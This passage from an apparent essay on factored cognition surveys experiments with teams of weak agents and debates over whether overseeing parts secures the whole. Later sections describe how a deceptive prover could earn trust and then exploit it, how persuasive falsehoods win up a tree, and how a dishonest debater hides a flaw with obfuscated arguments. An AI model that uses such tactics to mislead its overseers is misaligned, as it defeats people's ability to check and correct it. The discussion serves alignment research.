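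How much to put in the manual also affects safety. Part of HCH's appeal was that it would reason as sensible people do, so researchers would not have to foresee every way its reasoning could go wrong. The more its nodes simply follow a manual, the more its safety depends on what the manual's writers foresaw. Adding many extra checks could make the manual more robust, but the writers would have to think of those too. But a well-meaning stranger who sees one question for a few minutes might pass control to a dangerous process without realising it, and a manual could warn against that. It is not obvious whether it is safer to rely on the stranger's good intentions or the writers' foresight.

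### Who sends each problem where

Someone using a manual also has to find the right page, and Fodor based an argument about the whole mind on a similar difficulty. In his 2000 book *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way*, he argued against massive modularity, the view that the mind consists entirely or almost entirely of specialised mechanisms called modules. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides and John Tooby had proposed, for example, a module for noticing when someone cheats in an exchange.

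Clarke's *The Mind Almost Works That Way* sets out Fodor's argument about a mind with only two modules, one for thinking about triangles and one for thinking about squares. Each module switches on when it meets a representation with the right label, so something has to attach the labels. If one mechanism labels both shapes, it is less specialised than either module, so the mind is not made only of equally specialised parts. If each shape has its own labelling mechanism, something has to send the triangles to one and the squares to the other. That something is again either a less specialised mechanism or a pair of mechanisms whose inputs must also be sorted, and so on without end.

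The senses could stop the regress if triangles and squares affected the eye so differently that they could be sorted by that difference alone. Fodor thinks sorting by sensory differences is hopeless for most of what people think about. Before a module can notice cheating, for example, something must recognise that an exchange is taking place. The clues are often subtle, and no particular pattern of light or sound identifies an exchange.

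Defenders of modules answer that nothing has to sort information among them. Barrett and Kurzban, in *Modularity in Cognition*, point out that light and sound reach both the eyes and the ears, but each organ responds only to its own kind of input. Barrett had developed the idea in *Enzymatic computation and cognitive modularity* by comparing modules to enzymes, the molecules that drive chemical reactions in cells. Many kinds of enzyme share the same mixture of molecules. Each acts only on molecules that fit it and returns the result to the mixture for others to use. It can also attach a tag that changes how other enzymes treat a molecule. Modules could likewise take what they need from a common pool of information.

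This defeats Fodor's argument as a proof that a fully modular mind is impossible, but it moves the task of recognition into the locks. An eye responds to light because of its chemistry, whereas a module for detecting cheating would need a lock that fits cases as different as a dishonest car sale, an unpaid favour and a broken promise, but nothing that isn't cheating. *On the input problem for massive modularity* similarly concludes that the regress does not refute massive modularity, but that how a mind recognises what kind of situation it is in remains a real problem for every theory of the mind.

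Sperber (2001), *In Defense of Massive Modularity*, suggests how modules might take turns without a supervisor. In his example, someone wakes up, sees a wet street and is about to conclude that it has rained. But the street is washed on the first of every month, and today is the first. Fodor would ask what decides that this fact is relevant. Sperber answers that modules compete for limited resources, and those with the most noticeable inputs tend to get them. Seeing the wet street and knowing the date both make the washing schedule more prominent, so it is more likely to come to mind in time to block the conclusion. On this picture, the network as a whole does the thinking, rather than any single module. Sperber admits that the idea is vague, and it works only if relevant facts usually become prominent when they are needed.

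Clarke doubts that people need general-purpose thinking to recognise an exchange. A mind that had to think about every such detail would stall, and people seem to do most of this sorting without noticing. This counts against deliberate sorting, but an unconscious mechanism could still be general. Clarke accepts that different kinds of information probably come together somewhere in the mind, and he reads Cosmides and Tooby as allowing for this too. If he is right, Fodor's argument does not refute their actual view.

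Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021), in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*, think Fodor and evolutionary psychologists misunderstand each other because they describe the mind in different ways. They say that Fodor describes it as it seems to its owner, with a central self that receives reports from its modules, while evolutionary psychologists describe it as a set of mechanisms with no such self among them. If they are right, Fodor demands a central place partly because he assumes a homunculus that he never explains through simpler mechanisms. But his question about triangles and squares is about mechanisms, so it still needs an answer.

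The modules' answers also have to be combined. Planning a dinner may involve facts about food, money and who dislikes whom, and a module that handles only one of these could not put them together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* describes a proposal that language combines them, because a sentence can join ideas from any subject. Task trees rely on language in much the same way, since a node can read answers on any subject only if they are all in words.

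MAKER avoided Fodor's problem because every call went to the same general-purpose model, which could have handled any piece. That makes sorting the pieces easy, but it means every node has a broad ability. Meyerson and colleagues expect more general systems to use different models for different roles. Those systems will need some way to choose among the models.

The chooser would need to be less specialised than the models it chose among, as Fodor says, but it would not have to be cleverer. A hospital receptionist can send someone with a broken arm to the right surgeon without knowing how to set a bone. A homuncular functionalist can accept a receptionist like that, as long as someone can explain the sorting in terms of simpler parts. A patient who is always tired and might need any of a dozen specialists is a harder case, because anyone who knew which one they needed would already have done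 much of the diagnosis.

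## How far teams of weak agents have got on hard tasks

MAKER's designers gave every call the rule for solving the puzzle, so its million correct moves don't show whether weak agents can find a method themselves. Ought first studied that question with people, giving them very little time to make them weak agents.

### Ten minutes on a programming problem

In autumn 2018, Ought ran an experiment called relay programming. Players worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems need some mathematics and a working program. One of the simpler puzzles asks how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Each player had ten minutes, then handed their notes and code to someone who had not seen any of the earlier work. The chain ended when a player got the right answer, which the website could confirm. One person working alone would have needed 20 to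 90 minutes.

Ought was also building an app that required people to answer questions by asking subquestions. The relay dropped that requirement because the team wanted to see how people would choose to divide the work (Ought, 2018). Players were given no method, and each player had only ten minutes, which was too short to solve a problem alone.

In Ought's relay experiment, 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. They worked for a total of 48 hours, an average of 72 minutes per problem, which is about as long as one person might have needed. But the hours were spread unevenly, and 15 problems never had more than five players. Ought had no comparison group of people working on the same problems individually, so it could say only that inexperienced players were probably less efficient in relay than alone.

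The failures are more informative than the score. The longest chain had 41 players, who worked for nearly seven hours in total. One line of their code handled the first digit of a number incorrectly, and the mistake was still there when the last player finished. To find it, a player would have had to understand a large program in ten minutes. One player recalled that some problems came with ten pages of notes, which took the whole turn to read. Ought had pointed out in its taxonomy of amplification methods that a chain of people can think for as long as it likes if each person can read and write the notes in the time available, but players could not do this on the harder problems.

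The same player made the most progress when somebody had left a clear next step. For example, one problem needed a fast test for whether a number is prime, which a programmer can write in ten minutes without knowing what it is for. Players also began to mark which notes their successors could skip, and some spent their turns tidying up instead of programming. They were starting to work out how to organise a relay, but few chains lasted long enough to benefit.

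### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought's next experiment (2020) used film reviews to test whether people could judge an argument when none of them saw all of it. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert supported the claim with several subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. Judges who had not read the review then estimated how likely a single step was to hold, without seeing the others. The claim counted as true only if every step passed.

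Without seeing any argument, people could only guess, and they were right about 20 of 51 claims. With two layers of argument and the best scoring rule, the judges' combined verdicts were right for 69% of 49 claims, compared with 51% for calling every claim false. Together, the judges accepted ten of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones.

The best rule was to reject a claim if roughly the most sceptical judge of any step gave that step less than a 23% chance. Ought chose this rule after seeing the judgments, and other rules did much worse. Requiring a median judgment of at least 75% for each step, for example, lowered accuracy to 55%. Judges disagreed so widely about the same step that the result depended heavily on how Ought combined their estimates. A single layer of argument reached 65% with its own best rule, and the experiment was too small to show whether the second layer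 helped.

Requiring every step to pass makes it hard for a true claim to get through. If judges independently passed each sound step 80% of the time, a sound four-step argument would pass only 41% of the time. Rejecting the false claims that got through often required context that no short quotation could supply. One such claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and the film a movie about "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature adults and mentioned that one was a college graduate, but the clues were scattered across the review.

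Together, the judges did something that none of them could do without the argument. However, they needed the argument only because they lacked the review, which any of them could have read in a few minutes. The experts who divided the argument had read the whole review. The experiment therefore tested whether weak judges can follow a good division, whereas the relay had tested whether weak workers can find one.

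In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment in which a model divided the tasks. They collected judgments on 3,957 questions of the sort an overseer might face, such as whether an AI agent's plan is unsafe. Google's Gemini model split each question into subtasks, answered those it was confident about and left the rest for a person. It could then divide any unresolved subtasks again. Committees of three people were right 62.5% of the time without this help and 64.5% with it, while Gemini alone scored about 63%.

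The people and Gemini made different mistakes, so combining their answers could have helped a lot. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 76.6%. But on the questions that Gemini got wrong, the committees' accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% when they worked from its subtasks. On one set of questions, about different cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people mostly reviewed its answers and added little. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Gemini's help. Still, people are unlikely to contribute much to a divided task when so few of the questions are left for them to answer.

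### Inputs too long for one node

Some tasks are too big for a node only because there is so much to read. In 2021, Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, including Christiano and Leike, trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole novels, which were far longer than the model could take in at once. Ordinary code cut a book into passages and the model summarised each one. The model then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until one was left. People could train the model by judging its work on a short piece of text, without having read the book.

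The results were mixed. Readers who knew the books gave the best model's summaries six out of seven only around 5% of the time, and five out of seven about 15% of the time. Summaries written by people averaged about six. Many of the model's summaries read like a list of events. This is a natural weakness of the method, because a node summarises chapter 2 without access to chapter 30, where a letter mentioned in chapter 2 may decide the plot. The researchers also chose how to divide the task, and they used the same division for every book.

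In late 2025, Alex Zhang and colleagues at MIT described recursive language models, a design in which the model decides how to divide the task. The model receives the question, but the long text is stored outside it in a programming environment. The model writes code to search the text and cut it into pieces, and it can call a fresh copy of a model on any piece. On a test of classifying thousands of short entries and then counting or comparing them, GPT-5-mini answered more than twice as many questions correctly this way as the larger GPT-5 did when it read everything at once. The cost per question was similar.

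This is good evidence that a weaker model can beat a stronger one by dividing the work, and the weaker model wrote the code that divided it. But the pieces were easy. GPT-5-mini can tell whether a question asks for a place or a person, and a program can count the results, so almost all the difficulty came from the number of entries. The obvious way to divide the work, a few entries at a time, was also the right one. No part of the test was like inventing an algorithm, where a subagent may fail to understand even a small piece.

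### Giving a single agent the same budget

A team usually uses more computing than one agent, and that alone can make the team look better. Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, cites an Anthropic research system in which a lead agent directed several subagents. It scored 90.2% higher than a single copy of Claude Opus 4 on the company's internal test but used several times as many tokens. Santos also describes Synedrion, a system for preparing tax returns, in which a team built on the small model GPT-4o-mini passed 45% of complex cases by Synedrion's worst-case measure. The larger GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 passed between 9% and 15%. Synedrion's designers had given the agents their roles and a way of testing the results, so the small model did not have to find a method itself.

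At the end of 2025, Yubin Kim and colleagues at Google and MIT made a broader comparison, giving single agents and four kinds of team the same tools and token budget. On financial analysis, where agents can look into different questions separately, a team with a coordinator did about 81% better than one agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than one agent. Teams also tended to stop helping once a single agent could do about 45% of a task. Because the budget was fixed, messages between agents left fewer tokens for the work itself.

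Santos's own study, a pilot from August 2026, varied only how finely the work was divided. The task was to decide how value added tax (VAT) applies to a sale, under simplified rules modelled on the European Union's. It had five steps: classify the goods or services, decide which country's tax applies, look up the rate, check for exemptions, and decide whether the reverse charge applies. Under the reverse charge, a business that buys from another country accounts for the tax itself, so the supplier doesn't add it to the bill.

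Santos used 40 invented cases and a program that worked out the right answer to each. One worker did all five steps, or two, three or five workers shared them, all using the same language model. With two workers, the first classified the goods and chose the country, and the second did everything else. Ordinary code assigned the steps in a fixed order and asked for another attempt when an answer failed its checks. Santos compared these arrangements with a single agent that had the same tools but no coordinating code, and ran every case five times.

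| Arrangement | Correct answers | Tokens per case |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent, no coordinating code | 75.5% | 11,899 |
| One worker | 72% | 11,317 |
| Two workers | 83% | 14,590 |
| Three workers | 83% | 13,591 |
| Five workers | 77% | 15,845 |
| Single agent with a longer prompt | 76.5% | 13,230 |

The last row compares the single agent with the team of two at a roughly equal budget. Santos gave the single agent fuller instructions, worked examples and room for notes, until it used about as many tokens as the team. It gained only one percentage point and stayed 6.5 points behind. With 40 cases, the 95% confidence interval for that gap runs from 16.5 points behind the team to 2.5 points ahead of it. Under the rule Santos set in advance, this means the team's advantage could be due to its larger budget. None of the four main comparisons was statistically significant after correction for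 the number of tests.

The first mistake tended to come at a different step depending on how the task was divided. In 30 of the single agent's 49 wrong answers, it was the choice of country. The team of two never made its first mistake at that step. With five workers, 39 of the 46 wrong answers first went wrong at the last step, where one worker had to combine the others' results. Dividing the task more finely made the early steps more reliable but made the results harder to combine.

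Santos also planted a false but correctly formatted result in each case. These false results did the most damage where the work was most finely divided. In the team of five, for example, the worker that looks up the rate sees the country and type of goods that others have chosen, but not the original invoice, so it has little chance of noticing the error.

Another of these tests suggests that extra computing can raise accuracy substantially without a team. Santos forced a worker to time out partway through each case and start again. The lone worker's accuracy then rose from 72% to 88%, higher than any team's in the main experiment, while its token use rose to about 33,000 per case. Santos hadn't designed this as a test of budgets, and restarting might help for some other reason. But the result is a reason not to credit a team with any improvement that one agent could have made by using more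 tokens.

The pilot provides little evidence on whether weak agents can together produce an ability none of them has. One agent could already do three-quarters of the cases, and Santos had fixed the five steps beforehand. The study is more useful as a model of how to compare ways of dividing a task, because so little else changed between them.

### Proofs of millions of lines

The most impressive results of 2026 came from teams of agents that translated famous proofs into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. In October, the company Axiom Math released a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and the classification lists all the building blocks of finite groups. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the original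 proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Dozens of agents, directed by the company's engineers and mathematicians, turned it into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

Anthropic had published a checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem the month before. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. The proof took 11 days, though Anthropic says people had expected it to take years. The agents worked on Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, helped build. The platform arranges mathematical statements in a tree, linked by their proofs, and tracks which theorems depend on which, so people and agents can work on different parts at once. The finished proof contains 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines, or about 440 lines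 per theorem.

These are real task trees, and no agent could have read or written so much code at once. Lean also removes some of the problems that stopped the relay players. Once Lean has accepted a theorem, an agent can use it without reading its proof or trusting whoever wrote it. A false step can't pass unnoticed from one agent to the next, the way the faulty line of code passed through the chain of 41 players. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* confirms that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and contains no unproved placeholders. But Lean can't check whether a definition means what mathematicians intend. If an agent defined "simple group" wrongly, every later proof could be valid but about something other than simple groups.

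This way of working also suits today's agents. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents as working together efficiently when each can treat the others like tools, making a definite request and getting a definite reply, but as struggling when they have to deal with one another as lasting colleagues with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. Proving theorems in Lean fits the first case well, because the request is a precisely stated theorem and the reply is a proof that Lean accepts.

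The agents that produced the Fermat proof were not weak by any ordinary standard, though. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes their model as roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, one of the strongest models then available. Such an agent can follow advanced mathematics and write a long proof without help. The team added scale and a way to keep thousands of results in order, but each agent already had most of the mathematical skill.

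The agents also started from proofs that people had found. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues show the initial blueprint they gave the agents, which took its statements from published papers and books. Critics doubt that a tree of agents could reproduce flashes of insight, but any that this proof needed were mostly in those publications already. Filling in the missing steps still took a great deal of reasoning.

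The published proof was wrong in places, so the team could not simply copy it. Axiom counts 34 noteworthy places where the team had to depart from the published record. The most serious was in the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where the team found a problem in the argument and proved the theorem another way. The work also produced a new result in group theory. All this goes well beyond translation, but mathematicians directed the agents throughout, so the new proof of the theorem doesn't show what the agents would have found alone.

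By November, 1,000 agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2 had reproduced the Fermat proof. Martin reports that they used general tools and a shared database. The first team had depended on Prove2Me, so the newer agents apparently needed less of an organisation built for mathematics. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model formalised the proof in 30 hours, about a ninth of the original 11 days. However, the model, the number of agents and the tools had all changed. Measuring how much the larger team contributed would require running the same model with fewer agents for correspondingly longer. Testing whether weaker agents could have managed it at all would require giving a much smaller model the same tools, blueprint and total budget. That comparison would be fair because Lean checks every proof by the same rules, whichever model wrote it.

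### The comparison still missing

None of these experiments meets all four conditions: the nodes are weak, no one supplies a method, the task is beyond each node, and a single agent gets an equal budget. The relay missed only the last, because it had no comparison group of people working alone for the same total time. Among the tests with models, GPT-5-mini's success on long texts comes closest, but that task was hard because of its length, and the missing test needs a problem with difficult ideas.

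Such a test could use a small model and problems too recent for the model to have seen their solutions or a way of dividing the problems. The team's instructions would have to be the same for every problem and contain no hints about how to solve any of them. Otherwise, the designers might supply the insight that the agents were supposed to find. Scoring would be simple if a program could check the answers.

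The choice of what to compare the team with matters just as much. One rival should be a single copy of the model that works through the problem at length, using as many tokens as the whole team. Another should be many copies that each try the whole problem separately, with the same program picking out any correct answer. Suppose one attempt has a 1% chance of solving a problem. Then the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is

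1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A team that solved 60% of such problems with the same budget would do much better than a single attempt by one node, but slightly worse than repeated attempts by that node. For this question, a task is beyond a node only if the node would still fail with the team's whole budget to itself.

A third comparison, with a larger model that costs the same to run, would show whether a team of small models is worth using, but not where the team's ability came from. The team might lose to the larger model and still do what one small model could not do alone with any amount of extra time, which is what defenders of factored cognition need to show.

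If the team clearly beat both of the small model's other arrangements, that would be strong evidence that weak agents can create an ability by organising themselves. If it lost, it might be hard to tell whether the agents had divided the problem badly or no better division existed. Ought had a similar difficulty after the relay, when it couldn't tell whether the problems, the mix of players or the software was to blame. Giving a second team a division devised by experts would help to separate the two explanations. If that team succeeded with the same nodes and budget, the first team's weakness would be in finding a good division, and the experts would have supplied that ability.

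## Whether overseeing each part amounts to overseeing the whole

A team of weak agents could outperform every rival with the same budget and still do something that none of its members would want. Yudkowsky put this worry first in his 2018 objections to amplification. He and Christiano agree that a system made of well-meaning parts isn't always well-meaning as a whole, but they disagree about whether some further condition could ensure that it is.

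### Good people running a program they can't read

Yudkowsky thinks Searle's Chinese Room could understand Chinese even though the person inside doesn't, which would leave that person with no control over what the room does. If the room orders a meal in Chinese, the person can't make it order a dish they like, because they don't know which symbols are about food.

Wentworth pointed out that the people in some versions of HCH could run a program for a very powerful AI if each of them acted as a transistor, but he called this useless for alignment. If a million kind people each acted as an AND gate, writing 1 only when both of the slips they received had a 1 on them, none of them could tell from the slips whether they were designing a medicine or a poison. Yudkowsky added that letting them break the rules wouldn't help. Someone who occasionally wrote 0 out of caution would be as likely to spoil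 the medicine as the poison.

The argument amounts to a dilemma for anyone who wants to trust a task tree because its nodes are trustworthy:

1. Either the nodes understand what the whole tree is doing or they don't.
2. If they don't, their good intentions can't steer it, because they can't tell which of their actions will lead to harm.
3. If they do, they already had the ability that the tree was supposed to produce.

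The third step overlooks that a result is often easier to understand than to find. Many people who could never have discovered Ramanujan's continued fraction can check that it gives the right house number. A tree of subagents could therefore find things that its members would understand only afterwards.

The second step is convincing for people who act as gates, but people who understand part of a task can sometimes recognise harm. A chemist asked how to carry out a single reaction may know that it is mainly used to make nerve gas, even if nobody has told her about the rest of the project. But someone could divide a harmful plan so that no step looks suspicious. The dilemma doesn't prove that a tree of good people is untrustworthy, but anyone who defends such a tree needs some reason to trust it besides the people's goodness.

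### Avoiding harmful optimisation

Christiano replied that he had never argued a system made of aligned parts must be aligned. In his view, systems become harmful through optimisation, when something in them searches for whatever best achieves a goal that people don't share. His plan is to start with weak agents that don't search in this way, combine them in a way that adds ability but no harmful search, and repeat.

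On this view, a node doesn't have to understand the final answer. The tree that adds up a million numbers is trustworthy because of how it works, even though no node reads the whole list, and none of them aims for a total that will please someone.

Harder tasks don't have such a simple procedure, and someone has to make sure that the people acting as gates aren't running a harmful search without knowing it. Christiano accepts that well-meaning agents can do this and that it would put him "back to square one". But if a tree can invent an algorithm through steps that its members understand, it doesn't need to run a program they don't understand. The dispute about safety therefore depends partly on how far people can divide thinking into parts.

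Yudkowsky gives an example of how hard it is to rule out a hidden purpose. Someone asks an AI for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube, and tests show that it does. The program might also use the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals, which those tests would not detect. An exact imitation of an honest person would not add such a feature, and Yudkowsky thought this was the most interesting idea behind amplification. But he expected exact imitation to require an AI that was already dangerously capable.

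Christiano didn't expect exact imitation either. He wanted a stronger overseer to look inside each model as it was trained and find out whether it had chosen an action for a harmful reason. In amplification, this overseer is the person together with their helpers. He also wanted ways to find the rare situations where a model would behave badly. He considered both problems hard, and said that if either proved impossible, he would largely accept that his approach was doomed.

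### Messages that win on the way up

A tree can also start a harmful search without anyone intending it. In Wentworth's example, a helper far down the tree ignores the question and reports that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else, with an argument for why. If the argument is persuasive, each person up the tree passes it on. Persuasive messages also come up through other branches, and people have to choose which to pass on. The messages that reach the top are the ones people found most persuasive, whether or not they are true.

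Suppose each person hears from two helpers and passes on the more convincing message. After 20 levels of choices, the most convincing of 1,048,576 starting messages reaches the top. If one message in 100,000 is false but more convincing than any true one, there will be about ten of these, and one will almost certainly reach the top. With only ten levels, there would be 1,024 starting messages and about a 1% chance that a false one reaches the top. The people are equally honest and careful in both cases, but the extra levels amount to a much more thorough search for convincing falsehoods.

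The seriousness of this problem depends on what people may pass on. In the adding tree, someone who asked for a total can ignore an urgent warning, and a wrong total is no more persuasive than the right one. A question about which policy to adopt leaves much more room for persuasion. Another participant in the discussion suggested giving the people laboratories, so that claims would have to hold up in experiments as well as convince readers. Wentworth said this would make him much more optimistic.

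He also guessed that a society of copies of himself would cope, because they would watch for persuasive falsehoods. But he distrusted this guess, since most people probably think the same of their own copies, and most of them are probably wrong. Shah agreed that this kind of selection could be a major problem, but he didn't think the evidence from real organisations showed that it was enough to make teams of agents useless.

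### Knowing whatever the system knows

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano tried to define how much an overseer has to know. He also expected ideas to spread by selection in a large enough group of people, and he wanted the overseer to know anything that those ideas got right. He calls a question-answering system A "ascription universal" if it is better informed than any simpler computation C. To compare them, someone has to work out what each of them believes:

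- **A's beliefs** are the answers it gives to questions.
- **C's beliefs** are whatever someone could reasonably infer from its behaviour. For example, a chess program's moves might imply that it expects black to win.

A is better informed if an observer who knew both sets of beliefs would rely on A's. Let X be an unknown quantity, such as the chance that a dam will fail. If A's estimate is a and C's is c, the condition is roughly

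expected value of X, given a and c = a

If A puts the risk at 2% and C's behaviour implies 30%, the observer still believes 2%, because A has already taken into account everything useful that C knows. The full definition requires the same when the observer learns other facts about the two sets of beliefs.

No single system could be better informed than every possible computation, so Christiano lets the system, A, grow with the computation, C. He hopes that, for some fixed number k, HCH with a budget of kN steps would know whatever HCH with a budget of N steps knows.

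Suppose C designs a computer that contains a secret way for an attacker to take control of it. If the attack would work, a universal overseer knows about it. It would also know about the phone signals from the Rubik's Cube program if the AI that wrote the program did. This offers a way out of the dilemma, because no single node has to understand the whole design as long as the tree can find out whether it contains anything dangerous. But the tree's answer must be reliable, and Christiano thought that a team might need extra protection against going wrong in unusual situations.

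The definition also depends on the observer, who will not expect C to trick A but could be mistaken. Christiano considered this good enough for his purpose, which was to remove the particular reasons people have for expecting disaster.

Zhu's question about Ramanujan tested this idea, because a universal HCH should know everything known by an AI that proves theorems the way Ramanujan did. A reader guessed that HCH would have to work out how and why the prover worked, then reason the same way. That could take far more steps than Christiano assumed. If the prover takes a million steps and k is 10, HCH has ten million steps to understand it. If the number of steps needed to understand the prover grows with the square of the prover's own steps, HCH needs a trillion. Another reader suggested treating any computation that HCH can't understand within its budget as a problem. This would be safer,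 but it might exclude the provers that people most want to use.

Christiano replied in a related discussion that an overseer may use an intuition simply "because it works", so HCH could rely on the prover's record of true claims. HCH needs more than this record only when the prover's thinking reflects further facts that the record can't confirm. The difficult case is a prover that makes true claims to win people's trust and plans to exploit it later. The overseer has to know about this plan, but it doesn't need Ramanujan's intuition about fractions.

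This makes the task smaller, but the facts that remain are the ones a deceptive system would try to hide. Christiano suggested that the hypothesis "its claims are true" starts out more likely than "its claims are true when people can check them". A reader objected that the second might still have a probability of almost 50%. The prover's record can't distinguish the two, because every checked claim would be true under either hypothesis. If the first starts out twice as likely as the second, it is still only twice as likely after a million checked claims have proved true. If these are the only two possibilities, there is a one in three chance that the prover is unreliable on claims nobody can check.

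### A flaw that nobody can find

Debate offers evidence beyond a system's record, because a second AI can earn a reward by pointing out a problem it knows about. Irving and colleagues' theorem about debate assumes that this opponent plays perfectly and can always find a false step. Barnes and Christiano found in *Debate update* (2020) that real opponents often can't.

Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics problems in front of judges who had passed a test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easier physics question wrong. They changed the rules to stop various tricks that dishonest debaters found. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and decide later what it meant. The new rules let an opponent question a copy of the debater saved at the time of the statement. Since nobody can copy a person, a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that point answered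 instead.

Barnes and Christiano had no remedy for obfuscated arguments, in which neither debater knows where the fatal mistake is. They illustrate the tactic with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knew its factors. A dishonest debater arguing that it is prime can pick a number X and make two claims, that RSA-2048 has no factor below X and that it has none above X. The opponent knows that at least one claim is false, but can't tell which without learning something about the factors.

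They also give a general recipe from logic, which works in much the same way as this version. Suppose a debater wants to defend a false claim, F, and picks a digit of pi that nobody has calculated. The debater then makes two claims:

1. Either the digit is odd, or F is true.
2. Either the digit is even, or F is true.

The digit must be odd or even, so the two claims together imply F. Because F is false, exactly one of the two claims is false, and an opponent who doesn't know the digit can't tell which. The debater can defend each claim in the same way with a new digit. Exactly one claim is false among the 1,024 that exist after ten rounds, or the 1,048,576 after twenty.

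A judge would notice that the digits of pi have nothing to do with F. In the physics debates, however, debaters could use claims that sounded relevant. A debater picks a claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely if that answer is wrong, argues that the claim supports their answer, and repeats this with more claims. Barnes and Christiano thought they could do this for every physics problem they were studying.

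Honest arguments can look much like dishonest ones. One honest argument had reached about 30 steps and another more than 20 before either was fully written out. Judges often had to be at least 99% confident about a step to favour the honest side, which is hard for someone who doesn't know physics. An experienced physicist might feel that the dishonest argument approaches the problem unnaturally, but that feeling comes from having solved many problems and is hard to convey to the judge in a debate.

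Checking the parts can give little assurance about the whole. If one step in 1,000 is false, a judge who checks ten at random has a 1% chance of finding it, and would have to check 950 for a 95% chance. The judge could be right to approve 999 steps and still accept a false conclusion. In amplification, too, a tree may contain questions that the model can't answer, and nobody can always tell it from a good tree without unpacking all of it.

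Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debate would let people trust arguments of any length, as long as they could understand each step. They concluded that people could trust only arguments that are short enough to check or that fail only if they contain many mistakes. Doubly-efficient debate avoids this problem by making the debaters write out the whole argument. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version of an AI's reasoning that people can judge may be far too long to write out, even when the AI's own calculation is short.

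### Estimating instead of finding

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a debate in which the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw:

1. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each possible combination of true and false subclaims.
3. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks Bob has got wrong, and says whether his figure is too high or too low.
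4. She divides that subclaim, and Bob estimates again. If his new estimates imply a different probability for it, Alice gains the difference if she named the right direction and loses it if she didn't.
5. They continue until they reach a claim that a person can judge, and the person's verdict replaces Bob's estimate.

Suppose Alice's argument has ten subclaims, all of which must be true, and everyone knows that exactly one is false. Bob can say so without knowing which one it is. He gives the whole argument no chance of being right and each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. If Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, she can only pick at random. Suppose she says that Bob's 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten the subclaim is true and she gains 0.1, and otherwise she loses 0.9. Her average gain is

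0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

She therefore gains nothing by hiding the flaw from herself as well as from Bob.

The proof covers much more complicated strategies. Let d be the number of levels and ρ a measure, explained below, of how sensitive the argument is to mistakes in its parts. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ at each level. If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument isn't too sensitive, she can make sure of an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). Whatever strategy she uses, Bob has a reply that limits her average payoff to

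(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + a small error

Alice therefore does best by answering correctly. Bob needs more computation than she does, by an amount that includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims. This factor is 64 for two subclaims but more than a billion for ten, so Alice has to divide each claim into only a few parts. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but it constructs him by a method that requires knowing the right answers, so in practice training would have to find him some other way.

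An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ times ε. Suppose the conclusion is that most of 99 published papers support a certain drug. If 66 support it, at least 17 of those, about a quarter, would have to be wrong to change the conclusion, so ρ is about 4. If only 50 support it, one wrong paper is enough, so ρ is 50. A proof with 1,000 steps, all of them necessary, has a ρ of 1,000. The first version of this work defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and a July 2026 revision corrects this.

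Alice needs a stable argument to win honestly, but Bob can defeat false arguments without stability. If Alice has only unstable arguments for a true claim, she loses, because the protocol can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones. In such cases the method is safe but useless. Barnes admired the mathematics but said it shouldn't greatly change anyone's view of how serious obfuscated arguments are. The problem she had raised was how to tell long honest arguments from dishonest ones, and people could always have stayed safe by ignoring both.

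Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest dividing the work so that AIs prove mathematical claims in Lean and debate claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. This would cover a lot of science, but some arguments are neither formal nor robust. For example, a plan for a dangerous experiment may depend on 30 precautions that all have to work, and no program can check whether they will.

The guarantee also applies only to Alice's average over many questions, so she could still give a wrong answer to a rare but important one. It assumes that Bob can use whatever methods Alice uses to answer questions. In an online discussion of the work, one of its defenders accepted that if Alice were much stronger than Bob, or a very different model, she could make arguments he couldn't deal with.

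### Checking parts at random

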